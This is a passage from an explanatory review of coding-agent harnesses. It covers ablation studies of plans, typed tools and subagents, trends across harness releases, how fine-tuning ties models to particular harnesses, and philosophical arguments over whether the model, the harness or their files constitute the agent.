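The researchers also turned off extended reasoning for every model, which may have put mini-SWE-agent at a disadvantage. When Liu and Han turned it off for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on their 45 hard tasks, the model's pass rate fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose slightly in Claude Code and OpenCode. But that result comes from one small model, and reasoning was also off in the SWE-bench Pro runs, where the harnesses nearly tied. The lack of reasoning could explain the ProgramBench gap only if reasoning matters more for writing a program than for fixing a bug.

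The type of task is the most plausible explanation, because the same models and harnesses produced a large gap on one benchmark and a small one on the other. A typical bug fix changes a few functions and follows a familiar routine. For ProgramBench, the agent has to find out what an existing program does and then write thousands of lines of code, so a harness has more to help with.

The scoring may add to the contrast. If a better harness leads to a program that passes 50% of its tests instead of 40%, the ProgramBench score goes up, but SWE-bench Pro gives no credit for a bug fix that passes more tests if it still fails one. To find out how much of the gap is due to the task itself, researchers could repeat the ProgramBench comparison with reasoning on, the original 1,000-step limit and at least one rerun of each harness.

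## Which parts of a harness help which models

Two product harnesses differ in their tools, prompts and context management all at once, so comparing them can't show which part caused a difference in score. To find out, researchers run an ablation, in which they remove or add one part, keep everything else the same and measure the change. If a harness scores 50% with a planning tool and 45% without it, the tool adds 5 percentage points in that harness, for that model and those tasks.

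### Written plans

Fan and colleagues ablated planning and tools in the harness they had used to compare context policies. Planning here means a written plan that the model creates and updates through a tool called `update_plan`. The harness asks for a plan before the first action and includes only the latest version in every input. Without it, the model could still plan in its own reasoning, so the experiment tests the written plan, not planning in general.

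The other ablation removed the typed tools, each of which does one job and takes named arguments, such as `read_file` and `edit_file`. The model then had to do the same work through the shell. These are the pass rates and costs per task on SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | Plan and typed tools | No plan | Shell only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2%, $0.09 | 13.6%, $0.02 | 10.2%, $0.03 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0%, $0.34 | 46.6%, $0.25 | 42.4%, $0.35 |
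| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8%, $2.33 | 67.8%, $3.31 | 69.4%, $1.11 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6%, $3.14 | 69.0%, $4.65 | 45.4%, $1.72 |

The plan raised the smallest model's pass rate by 11.6 percentage points, or 58 of the 500 tasks. It also cut the share of that model's runs that soon ended with no edit from more than half (see the section on stopping) to 27.8%, and the median run with the plan lasted 40 steps. The plan puts a list of unfinished items in every input, which presumably makes the model less likely to stop calling tools.

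For the two strongest models, the plan cut the cost by about 30% without significantly changing the pass rate. The median run of the 550B model fell from 108 steps to 74, mostly because the model did less checking after its edits. The plan therefore helped a strong model finish sooner, while it kept a weak one from stopping too soon. The 120B model got neither benefit, and it ended 24.4% of its runs without an edit when it had a plan, compared with 15.6% when it didn't.

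### Typed tools or a shell

Typed tools raised the 30B model's score by 15.0 points. With only a shell, the model still tried to call tools of the kind it had learned in training, which the harness couldn't run. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of these runs ended after such calls, and the average run length fell from 71 steps to 15. Qwen3.8-27B had made the same mistake in Goose.

The 550B model scored 3.6 points higher with only the shell and cost 53% less to run. It combined several operations in one command and made larger edits: the median size of its largest edit grew from 18 lines to 54. It also returned less often to files it had already edited, 1.5 times per task instead of 4.6.

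The Mistral model had the highest score with the full harness but lost 23.2 points without typed tools, so strong models can need them too. Of its shell-only runs, 32.8% ended without an edit. On Terminal-Bench, it scored 6.7 points higher with only the shell, a difference of just six tasks out of 89. When it had all the tools, it used the shell for 72% of its actions on Terminal-Bench and 40% on SWE-bench Verified. A model's familiarity with the shell for a given kind of work seems to matter as much as its general ability.

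The tool ablation also removed two safeguards. The typed tools block edits to files that the model hasn't read, and they check Python files for errors after each edit. The shell-only version does neither, so the 15.0 points may include the effect of these safeguards. The 550B model's gain was statistically significant, but it comes from a single run, and Liu and Han saw a significant gap of similar size shrink by almost half when they averaged two runs.

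Other experiments also found no tool set that is best for every model. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, compared a full set of tools with a shell alone and with code execution alone. According to Liu and Han's summary, pass rates were tied, and costs depended on the task and the agent. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) recommends giving each family of models the tools it learned in training. In its tests, a simple ReAct loop matched or beat the model makers' published scores, within the margin of error, in 61 of 66 comparisons.

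### Adding parts to a minimal harness

*Beyond the Model* added parts to mini-SWE-agent, first one at a time and then all together, and tested each version on the 200 ProgramBench tasks. The version with all the parts is called NanoHarness.

| Part added | Qwen3.7-Max score | DeepSeek-V4-Pro score | Input tokens (Qwen, DeepSeek) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed file tools | +4.57 | +3.54 | +8%, +19% |
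| Task-specific subagents | +5.91 | +4.46 | +7%, −10% |
| General subagents | Lower | Lower | +10%, +52% |
| Written plan | Slightly higher | Slightly higher | +21%, +4% |
| Skills | Slightly higher | Higher | +13%, +3% |
| Context compression | −4.86 | −3.85 | −54%, −77% |
| All parts | +7.37 | +6.21 | +16%, +7% |

The researchers ran each version once. By the rough estimate in the previous section, chance could move a score by a point or two, so the small gains from planning may not be real.

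The task-specific subagents, which studied the original program's behaviour, compared the new program with it and reviewed the work before submission, helped most. The general subagents lowered the score. They had roles found in any software project, such as analysing requirements or designing the architecture. Because the largest gain in the table came from subagents designed for this kind of task, it may not carry over to bug fixes.

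The subagents seem to have helped by correcting how much the agent explored. In mini-SWE-agent, Qwen3.7-Max sometimes ran the original program far too often and sometimes hardly at all. When recreating jq, a JSON processor, it ran the original 133 times and passed 25% of the tests. With all the harness parts added, it ran the original 43 times and passed 68%. For calcurse, a calendar program, the number of runs rose from 3 to 45 and the share of tests passed rose from 62% to 75%.

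Compression more likely lowered the score by moving long tool results into files and leaving the model a short preview than by summarizing. The researchers think it removed requirements and debugging details that the agent needed later. But summaries seem to have played little part, because most runs probably never came near the compression budget of 350,000 tokens. Without compression, the average model call had only about 38,000 input tokens with Qwen and 71,000 with DeepSeek. With compression, the agents also stopped much sooner, after 62 steps instead of 104 with Qwen and 54 instead of 142 with DeepSeek.

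### Why the effects don't add up

For Qwen3.7-Max, the typed tools and the task-specific subagents gained 10.48 points between them when tested separately, but all the parts together gained only 7.37. Let *S*₀ be the score of the bare harness, and *a* and *b* the gains from two parts tested alone. The score with both is

*S* = *S*₀ + *a* + *b* + *i*

where *i* is the interaction, the amount by which the pair does better or worse than the sum.

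The interaction is negative when two parts fix the same failures. Suppose the bare harness passes 40 of 100 tests, and adding either part alone fixes ten of the failures. If six of those ten are the same for both parts, adding both fixes 14 failures instead of 20, so *i* is −6. Typed tools and subagents could easily overlap like this, since both change how the agent explores the project.

One part can also change the effect of another. Compression on its own cut Qwen's runs to 62 steps, but with all the parts in place the average was 134. The agent no longer stopped early, which probably removed some of the compression penalty.

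The experiment can't separate these interactions, because the researchers tested each part only alone or with all the others. The six parts in the table allow 2⁶ = 64 possible harnesses, and the researchers ran eight. A developer who keeps only the parts that help on their own could therefore end up with parts that duplicate one another, and could reject one that would have worked well in combination.

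### Assumptions that go out of date

Anthropic's general explanation for why a part helps one model and not another is that every component, in Rajasekaran's words, "encodes an assumption about what the model can't do on its own". As models improve, the assumption can become false, and the part then adds cost without helping. This happened to Anthropic's context resets when Opus 4.5 replaced Sonnet 4.5. It also happened to the sprints in Rajasekaran's harness.

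Fan and colleagues' results mostly agree with this. The typed tools are designed for a model that can't work reliably through a shell, which was true of the 30B model but not the 550B model. The written plan is designed for a model that loses track of the task, and only the 30B model clearly needed it for that. But the plan still saved money with the strong models by reducing their checking, so a developer who removed it because the original assumption was out of date would have paid more.

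How much a harness helps also depends on how hard the task is for the model. As models improved, OpenCode's advantage over mini-SWE-agent shrank on bug fixes but became consistent on ProgramBench, where models write whole programs. This is still hard enough that the strongest models can benefit from OpenCode's extra parts, while weaker models may be unable to use them.

Some parts of a harness become more useful as models improve. In Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% on BrowseComp, a test of web research, however large a compaction budget it had. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. The newer models are also better at research in general, so compaction doesn't account for the whole difference, but Sonnet's flat score suggests that it couldn't use the extra budget at all.

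Models' use of notes on disk has changed in the same way. In a game of Pokémon, Sonnet 3.5 had written 31 files after 14,000 steps, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon, and was still in the second town. After the same number of steps, Opus 4.6 had ten files, including a list of lessons from its own failures, and had won three gym badges. A better model still needs the notes folder because it, too, retains nothing between contexts.

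A harness that suits one model may also suit others, though less well. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) describes a harness that was improved by a program using GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting. On Terminal-Bench 2, the improved version scored 7.3 points more than the original at that setting, but only 2.3 points more at the settings just below and above it. It also improved results with three other models. The researchers suggest that weaker models rely on the working methods built into the harness, while a stronger model can work them out without it.

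Other parts protect the user and remain useful however capable the model is. A typed tool for sending an email or deleting a record gives the harness separate arguments to check, log or show to the user for approval, whereas a shell command arrives as a single string. Anthropic applies similar reasoning to passwords and access tokens. Its hosted service keeps tokens out of the sandbox where the model's code runs, so its safety doesn't depend on how capable the model is. Giving the agent a token with few permissions would assume that the model can't do much damage with it.

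### Thirty-five releases of one harness

A harness should improve from one release to the next if its developers regularly remove outdated parts and add useful ones. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's harness for its Qwen models. They ran each release twice on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using the same 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on their own server throughout.

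The pass rate averaged 30.5% and showed no significant upward trend. Its rank correlation with release order was 0.208 (*p* = 0.231), where 1 would mean that every release beat the one before. The best score, 39%, came from one of the earliest releases. But token use rose 71%, from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to nearly 668,000 in the latest ones.

The researchers attribute the increase to a first input that grew by 8% and to 18% more model calls per task. These changes alone seem too small to explain it, since they would raise the input from the preamble by 27% and the input from the history by about 40% under the formula for the inner loop. Each step must also have added more text in the later releases, or a few very long runs raised the average.

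Such an increase can go unnoticed. Between versions 0.1.4 and 0.1.5, released a day apart, tool calls rose from 7.3 to 10.6 per task and token use rose by 52%, while the pass rate stayed at 26.0%. The update included rewritten search tools and a different format for tool results. It passed all the project's automatic tests, but these check whether the code works, not how an agent behaves when using it.

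The flat trend doesn't mean that all the releases were equally good. Two runs of the same release disagreed on 12.3% of tasks, which implies a chance error of about 2.5 points in each release's average:

√(0.123 / 2 / 100) ≈ 0.025

Here 100 is the number of attempts per release. With an error of that size, 35 equally good releases would typically span about 10 points from best to worst. The actual scores spanned 16 points, from 23% to 39%, so some updates probably helped or harmed performance. Releases with a larger share of new features tended to score higher, but they also used more tokens.

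Two features of the experiment may have masked improvements in Qwen Code. Ben Sghaier and colleagues stopped every attempt after ten minutes, which disadvantages releases that take more steps. They also used one fairly weak model throughout, while Qwen Code's developers were presumably adapting the harness to newer ones. In addition, many changes, such as translating the user interface, were unrelated to fixing bugs.

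### How training moves harness work into the model

A developer can also keep the harness unchanged and train the model to work in it. One method is fine-tuning, which continues the model's training on recorded runs that solved their tasks. The model learns to produce the replies in those runs, given what the harness had sent up to each point. This teaches it how to fix bugs, along with that harness's tool names, output formats and usual order of work.

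Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tested how well such training carries over. Most public collections of recorded runs come from OpenHands. The researchers took four fine-tuned models and the two models they were made from, and compared their pass rates on SWE-bench Verified in four harnesses:

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, before fine-tuning | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
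| SWE-Lego, trained in OpenHands | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |
| SERA, trained by another method | 54.2% | 33.4% | 35.8% | 26.4% |
| Nex-N1, trained on mixed formats | 50.5% | 50.8% | 26.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, before fine-tuning | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| Nebius, trained in OpenHands | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |

The Nebius model scored 29 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands. SWE-Lego's score dropped even further in OpenCode because the harness couldn't parse the model's tool calls, so most runs contained no action it could carry out.

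Apart from that failure, every fine-tuned model beat its original version in every harness. Fine-tuning added 24.5 points to the Nebius model's score in OpenHands but only 6.4 in mini-SWE-agent, so about three quarters of the benefit depended on the harness. SWE-Lego gained slightly more in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands. The original models' scores vary less between harnesses in points, but not in proportion. Qwen3-32B scored 72% lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands, while the Nebius model scored 59% lower. Most of the OpenHands scores come from the models' makers, so differences in test conditions may explain part of the gaps.

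Thangarajah and colleagues think that much of what fails to carry over is planning, meaning how a model divides up the work and when it moves from reading code to changing it. When they gave a 30-billion-parameter Qwen coding model a plan written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, its pass rate in Claude Code rose from 42.8% to 57.8%. Sonnet could explore the project for up to 500 steps before writing the plan, so the plan probably also included what Sonnet had learned about the bug.

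They then fine-tuned the Qwen model on 576 successful Claude Code runs that each began with a plan. The trained model scored 52.8% when given no plan and 55.8% when it wrote its own. It had partly learned what the harness or a stronger model had previously supplied. Without a plan, it beat the original model by 10.0 points in Claude Code, 3.8 in mini-SWE-agent and 1.6 in OpenCode. Most of the gain was again specific to the training harness, and the gain in OpenCode could be due to chance. The experiment also didn't include a model trained on runs without plans, so practice with Claude Code's tools might explain much of the improvement.

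Training in several harnesses may make a model more adaptable, but the evidence is mixed. Nex-N1 was trained on runs in many formats and did equally well in OpenHands and Claude Code, but scored 35 points lower in mini-SWE-agent. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models trained across many harnesses handled harness changes better than models trained in one.

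### Models trained for their own harness

AI companies train models to work with particular harnesses. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, trains its model Composer inside its own harness by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the kinds of output that score well become more likely. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the training for Composer 2.5 used a simulated copy of Cursor's command-line harness. When the model made a wrong tool call, the system inserted text suggesting better ones and trained the model on the corrected output.

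Cursor also trains Composer to compact its own context. When the context reaches a set length during a training run, the model has to summarise it and continue from the summary. If the summary leaves out something important, the run is more likely to fail and earn a low score, so the model gradually learns what to keep. An ordinary harness relies on instructions in the summary prompt instead. Lu, Sun and colleagues describe a similar method in *Beyond the Context Window*, and it also allows training on tasks too long for one context window.

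OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) describes the model as the company's first trained to work across several context windows through compaction. The harness still has to detect when the window is filling up and start the compaction, but the model learns in training how to choose what to carry forward.

This kind of training complicates any test that swaps the harness and keeps the model fixed. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) splits an agent's score into two terms:

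score = *c*(*H*) − *d*(*M*, *H*)

Here *c* is the best score that any model could reach in harness *H*, and *d* is how far model *M* falls short of it. A new harness can raise *c* and still lower the score if the model hasn't learned to use it. In an experiment on small web tasks, letting a model send its clicks in batches raised *c* slightly but raised *d* about ten times as much, so the score fell. After further training with batched clicks, the model did better than one that had continued training with the original harness.

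The benefit of such training can also vary widely with the harness. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites gains of 0.6 to 22.6 points for a single model trained in different harnesses.

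## Whether the model or the harness is the agent

A coding agent consists of a model and a harness, and developers can move work such as planning from one to the other, but engineers speak of "the agent" as if it were one thing. Which part is the agent depends on the definition. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic systems, notes that no definition is widely accepted. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) mentions that he collected 211 definitions on Twitter and that a language model sorted them into 13 groups.

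### Definitions that draw a line

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024) calls any program that coordinates model calls and tools an "agentic system", and divides these systems into workflows and agents. In a workflow, code written in advance determines the order of the work, while in an agent, the model directs the process and chooses its tools as it goes. Repetition alone doesn't make a system an agent, since Anthropic
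classes a  loop in which one model call writes a draft and another criticises it as a workflow. By this standard, Rajasekaran's planner, generator and evaluator form a workflow that has an agent at each stage.

Willison's own definition is "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The loop is the inner loop described earlier. "To achieve a goal" means the loop has a stopping condition. Willison considered adding that a user sets the goal, but decided against it because a subagent gets its goal from another model. The definition doesn't require long-term memory, since the conversation holds what the agent needs for the current task.

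OpenAI's much looser definition, which a later post by Willison (2025) quotes from a press pack, covers any AI system that can do work independently on behalf of the user. Agentless would qualify, since it turns a bug report into a patch without further help.

### Definitions by degree

Other researchers treat agency as something a system can have more or less of. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, list four characteristics that increase it:

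- *Underspecification* is how far the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it.
- *Directness of impact* is how far its actions affect the world without a person in between.
- *Goal-directedness* is how far it acts as if its designers had built it for a particular measurable objective.
- *Long-term planning* is how far its decisions depend on one another over time, or its predictions reach into the future.

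A search engine helps with a literature review, but the user still has to choose the papers, read them and write the text. A program that produces the review from the topic alone is more agentic. For Chan and colleagues, autonomy alone doesn't make a system an agent. Many factory robots work for long periods without an operator, but they don't count as agents because they affect only the product they are making.

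Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate systems from 0 to 5 on four scales: autonomy, efficacy (how much the system can affect its environment), goal complexity and generality. ChatGPT-3.5 in a plain chat gets 2, 2, 3 and 3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools gets 3, 3, 4 and 3. The two systems differ in both the model and the tools, so the scores don't show what the tools alone add. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also point out that a single model's profile can vary hugely with its environment and the tools around it, so on their account a model has no fixed degree of agency.

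Neither of these accounts requires an agent to have experiences or a humanlike mind. In this section, saying that a model "chooses" an action means only that its output determines which action the harness runs.

### Four programs under each definition

The table applies the definitions to a fixed pipeline, a program that the user steers, a minimal harness and Huntley's outer loop. The last two rows are estimates because the researchers didn't rate those programs.

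| | Agentless | Aider | mini-SWE-agent | Ralph loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Workflow | Neither; the user directs the work | Agent | Agent that fixed code restarts |
| Willison | Not an agent | Not an agent; the model has no tools | Agent | Each run is an agent |
| Chan and colleagues | Direct, but little planning | Low on directness and underspecification | High on all four | High on all four, over a longer period |
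| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, autonomy | Depends on what counts as the agent | 2 | About 4 in a sandbox | About 4 in a sandbox |

Aider's automatic testing after an edit resembles a workflow. The code sets this sequence in advance, so the testing doesn't make Aider an agent in Anthropic's sense.

Huntley's original command runs forever, so its outer loop lacks the stopping condition in Willison's definition, although each run inside the loop has one. *The Ralph Wiggum Loop from First Principles* describes a variant that repeats until a test or type checker passes, so that variant as a whole fits the definition.

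Agentless is the hardest to rate. The program as a whole has a lot of autonomy because the user doesn't have to direct it during a run, but the model inside it has very little because the scripts determine what it does at each stage. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as freedom from external direction, which can come from a control mechanism as well as a person. Agentless's rating therefore depends on whether its scripts are part of the agent or control it from outside, which we can't determine from the scale.

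Guo and colleagues define an agent as something that perceives its environment, maintains state, makes decisions, acts and adapts to feedback. In mini-SWE-agent, the harness maintains the state and the model makes the decisions, while perceiving, acting and adapting require both, so only the combination of model and harness meets the definition.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

Disagreements about which part is the agent are often about which part is responsible for the multi-step behaviour. The question here is about causes. Chan and colleagues stress that calling a system agentic doesn't shift moral responsibility away from people, and Willison thinks that AI agents can't be accountable at all. Even as a word about causes, "responsible" can mean at least four things:

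- A part is *necessary* if the behaviour would stop without it.
- A part *chooses the next step* if it determines which of the available actions comes next.
- A part *explains a difference in outcome* if one agent did better than another because that part was different.
- A part *carries the goal over time* if it preserves the aim of the work and the progress so far.

The model and the surrounding program are necessary in all four examples. The answers differ for choosing the next step and carrying the goal:

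| | Agentless | Aider | mini-SWE-agent | Ralph loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the next step | The scripts | Mostly the user | The model | The model, within each run |
| Carries the goal | Files that the scripts pass on | The user and the conversation | The history | The prompt file, the plan and the code |

Whether the model or the harness explains a difference in outcome depends on what is being compared. If every entry on a leaderboard uses mini-SWE-agent, the harness explains none of the differences between entries, although they would all fail without it.

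An experiment by Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, shows how much the selection matters. They ran three models in three harnesses, twice each, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal harness had no retries and no context compression. The improved one had both, and the full one added self-checks, detection of repeated actions and a way to return to an earlier state. These are the average pass rates:

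| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The variance of the nine scores splits into three parts:

total = model + harness + interaction

The model part is the variance of the three models' averages, and the harness part is the variance of the three harnesses' averages. The interaction is the remaining variance, which arises when, for example, a harness helps one model more than another. In the table, the model accounts for 3% of the variance, the harness for 88% and the interaction for 9%.

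Dan and colleagues found the reverse on SWE-Bench Pro V2, where differences between models explained about nine times as much variation as differences between harnesses. Both results can be correct because the studies made different comparisons. Zhang and colleagues chose three models for their similar scores on a public leaderboard and built three harnesses that ranged from bare to elaborate, whereas Dan and colleagues compared models that differed more and harnesses that people already use. Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to long tasks and models of comparable ability, but their experiment can't show how much the choice among finished harnesses matters.

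### The argument for the harness

The argument that the harness is the agent has four premises:

1. A model call keeps no state after it ends and can't carry out an action.
2. Multi-step behaviour needs stored state and actions that take effect.
3. The harness supplies both.
4. The part that supplies them is the agent.

Zhang and colleagues put a version of this in terms of control theory, the study of systems that use feedback to regulate themselves. Let *s*ₜ be the state at step *t*, including the context and any stored memory. The harness turns this into the model's input, *c*(*s*ₜ), and the model responds with an action, *a*ₜ. The harness runs the action, observes the result *o*ₜ and uses all three to compute the next state:

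*s*ₜ₊₁ = *C*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ)

The model receives only what the harness puts in *c*(*s*ₜ) and keeps nothing between steps. Zhang and colleagues therefore call the harness the controller and credit it with adaptation, error recovery and coherence over long tasks.

A model call leaves no state behind, but every call uses the same weights, and the tendency to rerun a test after an edit or try another command when one fails is in those weights. A model can also reason through several stages of a plan within one call, so it does not always need stored state.

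In mini-SWE-agent, the harness supplies state and action only in a limited sense. It appends messages to a list, but their content comes from the user, the model and the commands, and the operating system runs the commands. If storage and execution were enough to make something an agent, the disk and the shell would count as agents too. The argument's weakest point is therefore its last premise, which treats a necessary part as the agent.

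The control-theory version has a similar weakness. A thermostat is a controller because it uses the temperature to determine whether to turn on the heating. In mini-SWE-agent, the model determines the next action from the current state, while the harness works more like the sensors and wiring.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that the harness determines the response to an error, and that a better model doesn't improve it. That is true of automatic retries, which run without the model. But when a command fails in mini-SWE-agent, the harness only adds the error message to the history, and the model determines what to try next. In the same harness, the strongest model Liu and Han tested passed more than twice as many of the hard tasks as the weakest.

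### The argument for the model

The case for the model starts from what it does during a run. Each premise has an objection:

| Premise | Objection |
|---|---|
| The model picks the actions | Only in some designs, and only from what the harness offers |
| The model writes the notes that later runs read | People and harnesses often determine what it must record |
| The model usually decides when to stop | The harness determines what counts as stopping |
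| The part that does these things is the agent | "The model" is a series of separate calls, and not always to one model |

The harness can influence the model's choices without making them. When Anthropic built an agent for SWE-bench, the model made mistakes with relative file paths after it moved out of the project's main folder. Anthropic changed the tool to require absolute paths, and the mistakes stopped, though the model still chose which file to open.

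The objection about notes is stronger for some harnesses than for others. Anthropic's initializer prompt requires a feature list, and StateHarness builds its working brief by fixed rules, but Claude Code's auto memory lets the model decide what is worth saving.

When a run stops always depends on both the model and the harness. A reply without a tool call ends the run only if the harness treats it as final, and the Ralph Wiggum plugin instead continues the run after such a reply. A step limit can also end a run that the model would have continued.

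The last objection is more serious when a harness uses several models. Claude Code can have an Opus model write a plan and a Sonnet model carry it out, so neither model determines the whole course of the work. In a typical run, though, every call applies the same weights to a history that is only added to. The calls then behave much like one continuous process, even though the model keeps no internal state between them.

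The argument that the model is the agent works well for choosing the next step in a model-driven loop. It doesn't work for Agentless or for most of what Aider does, and it doesn't establish that the model maintains the goal.

### The argument for the pair

Some researchers credit the model and the harness as a pair. They argue that because a harness can help one model and hurt another, no fixed share of the result belongs to either part.

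Vats and Golev recommend that leaderboards rank pairs of harness and model. Liu and Han likewise conclude that which harness is better depends on the model, because OpenCode trailed its rivals with one model and led with another.

Such effects exist, but they may be smaller than they look. Zhang and colleagues point to six reversals in their experiment, out of nine possible, where one model beat another in one harness and lost in a different one. Three of the six depend on a lead of half a point, or one attempt out of 200. The 9% share for interaction also includes chance. If 13% of outcomes changed between reruns, as at the median in Liu and Han's experiment, each score would have an error of about 1.8 points:

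√(0.13 / 2 / 200) ≈ 0.018

Errors of that size would by themselves produce an interaction about four fifths as large as the one in the table.

Vats and Golev's own data also show a difference between harnesses that held for both models they used. In OpenHands, 14 of the 100 runs failed because the agent accepted a plausible but wrong solution, while no runs in Goose or OpenCode failed this way. This consistency is evidence for crediting the harness separately, although two models are too few to establish that the effect is general.

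Even if the model and harness interact, they don't always have to share the credit. Researchers who keep the harness fixed can attribute a difference in scores to the model, although neither part has a fixed share of the score. Similarly, nobody can say how many of a room's 15 square metres are due to its length and how many to its width, but if two rooms are equally wide, the longer one is larger because of its length. The researchers' result may hold only for the harness they used.

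It is also unclear why only the model and the harness should get credit for the outcome. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, the task explained far more of the variation in outcomes than the model, the harness and their pairing combined. Developers choose the model and the harness but usually not the task, which is a practical reason to compare pairs but doesn't show that only the pair can be an agent.

Zhang and colleagues consider the objection that separating the model from the harness is a category error, because people always use them together. They accept that this describes finished products. But a ranking of models has to isolate what each model contributes, so it needs either one harness for every model or systematic tests across several harnesses. A programmer choosing between Claude Code and Codex can compare the two model-harness pairs as they are, but a company choosing a model for its own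 harness can't use that comparison in the same way.

### Four test cases

Changing one part of the system at a time shows which of the four meanings applies to it.

Suppose a person replaces the harness. The model writes a command, and the person runs it and pastes the result back with the earlier conversation, repeating this until the model stops writing commands. Given the same text and the same random draws, the model would produce the same sequence of actions as it would with the harness. DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 182 tool calls on a ProgramBench task, so at one minute per call the copying would take about three hours.

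The harness's work is still necessary, but a person can do it instead of software. The person carries out every action and keeps the whole history without choosing any of the steps, so it is odd to call the harness the agent for doing the same jobs. By Chan and colleagues' criteria, the system has become less agentic, because a person is now between the model and the project. If the person started to skip commands that looked unwise, they would also be choosing some of the steps.

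A loop makes a long run possible, but a weak model may not use it. Without a planning tool, the smallest Nemotron model in Fan and colleagues' harness usually stopped early without editing a file. The harness can compensate for some of this weakness, as the written plan did for that model.

In the extreme case, if the model produced random words, mini-SWE-agent would keep adding format-error messages until the run reached a limit. The run would have many steps, but none would bring the bug closer to being fixed.

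In the third case, a different model takes over after a context reset. One model works on a feature list for ten sessions, and another starts the eleventh with an empty history. If the files are good, the second model can continue with the next feature. It gets the goal from the files, since only the text and code the first model wrote remain.

A written plan can also pass on part of the method, as Claude Sonnet 4.5's plan did for a Qwen model in Thangarajah and colleagues' experiment. The new model still makes its own choices and might pick a different feature or misread a note. A developer could replace the harness at the same time, as long as the new one reads the same files, and then neither the original model nor the original harness would have lasted through the project.

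In the last case, somebody deletes the progress file between sessions of Anthropic's two-prompt harness. The next run can still work out most of what has happened from the feature list, the code and the git log. It would lose details recorded only in the progress file, such as the note in the earlier example about long titles overflowing the sidebar.

Deleting the feature list as well would do more damage, because the agent might declare the project finished too early. Anthropic added the list in response to that failure. The most important file in Huntley's loop is `PROMPT.md`, without which the shell would start each run with no instructions. All of these deletions leave the model and the harness intact, but they can change or end the work.

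### Whether the files are part of the agent

If files store the goal, they might be part of the agent too. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argue similarly that a notebook can be part of a person's mind. In their example, Inga and Otto both want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in the notebook where he keeps such facts, and both walk there.

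Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened his notebook, just as Inga believed it before she thought about it. The notebook does the job that memory does for Inga, since it is there whenever he needs it and he uses it routinely, so its location outside his body shouldn't matter. They add a Twin Otto, who is physically identical but once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. Twin Otto walks to 51st Street, so the difference in what the two men believe lies in their notebooks.

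The same pair is easy to build with coding agents. Two copies of one model run in the same harness, but one project's AGENTS.md requires `print` for messages and the other's requires `logging`. The agents write different code only because their instruction files differ. Xu and Wu's agents resembled Twin Otto in that they mostly followed an outdated instruction file over the surrounding code.

Not every file meets the standard of being available when needed. Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md at the start of every session, so its text is always there. One of Saha's agents had notes it could look up but never did, so those notes did not serve it as Otto's notebook serves him.

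The harness also affects whether a loaded note works like a memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto relies on his notebook as directly as Inga relies on her memory. They think it adds a needless step to say he believes only that the notebook gives a certain address. Saha's program deliberately adds that step by telling the model to verify each note, which gives the model a reason to treat the note as evidence. This is safer when notes may be out of date, but it makes them less like the agent's own memory.

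One common objection to the argument about Otto is weaker for coding agents. Critics say that written words, unlike the contents of a brain, need a reader to give them meaning. A coding agent's notes don't differ in this way from its record of the current run, because the model receives a line from a memory file and a result from ten steps ago as tokens in the same input. The contrast is instead between that input and the weights, which hold what the model learned in training.

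The comparison also fails because Otto still wants to see the exhibition when his notebook is closed, and he remembers to consult it. After a reset, the model has neither the goal nor a reason to look for it until the harness sends some text, so a coding agent relies on its files more than Otto relies on his notebook.

The philosopher Gertler separates two claims in the original argument. The first is that a device such as a calculator can be part of a person's thinking. The second, which she finds more contentious, is that a particular belief can be outside the brain. For a coding agent, the first claim would apply to tools such as pytest and the second to the notes. A developer can treat the notes as part of the system without deciding whether the agent believes anything.

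Shared files make the boundary harder to draw. Carlini's 16 agents all worked from one git repository. If the whole repository were part of each agent, the agents would overlap, and a programmer who corrected one line would alter the memory of all 16. It seems more useful to count an agent's own notes as part of it if the harness reliably supplies them, and to treat the rest of the repository as its environment. People write most CLAUDE.md files, so under this rule those files are closer to instructions from an employer than to memories.
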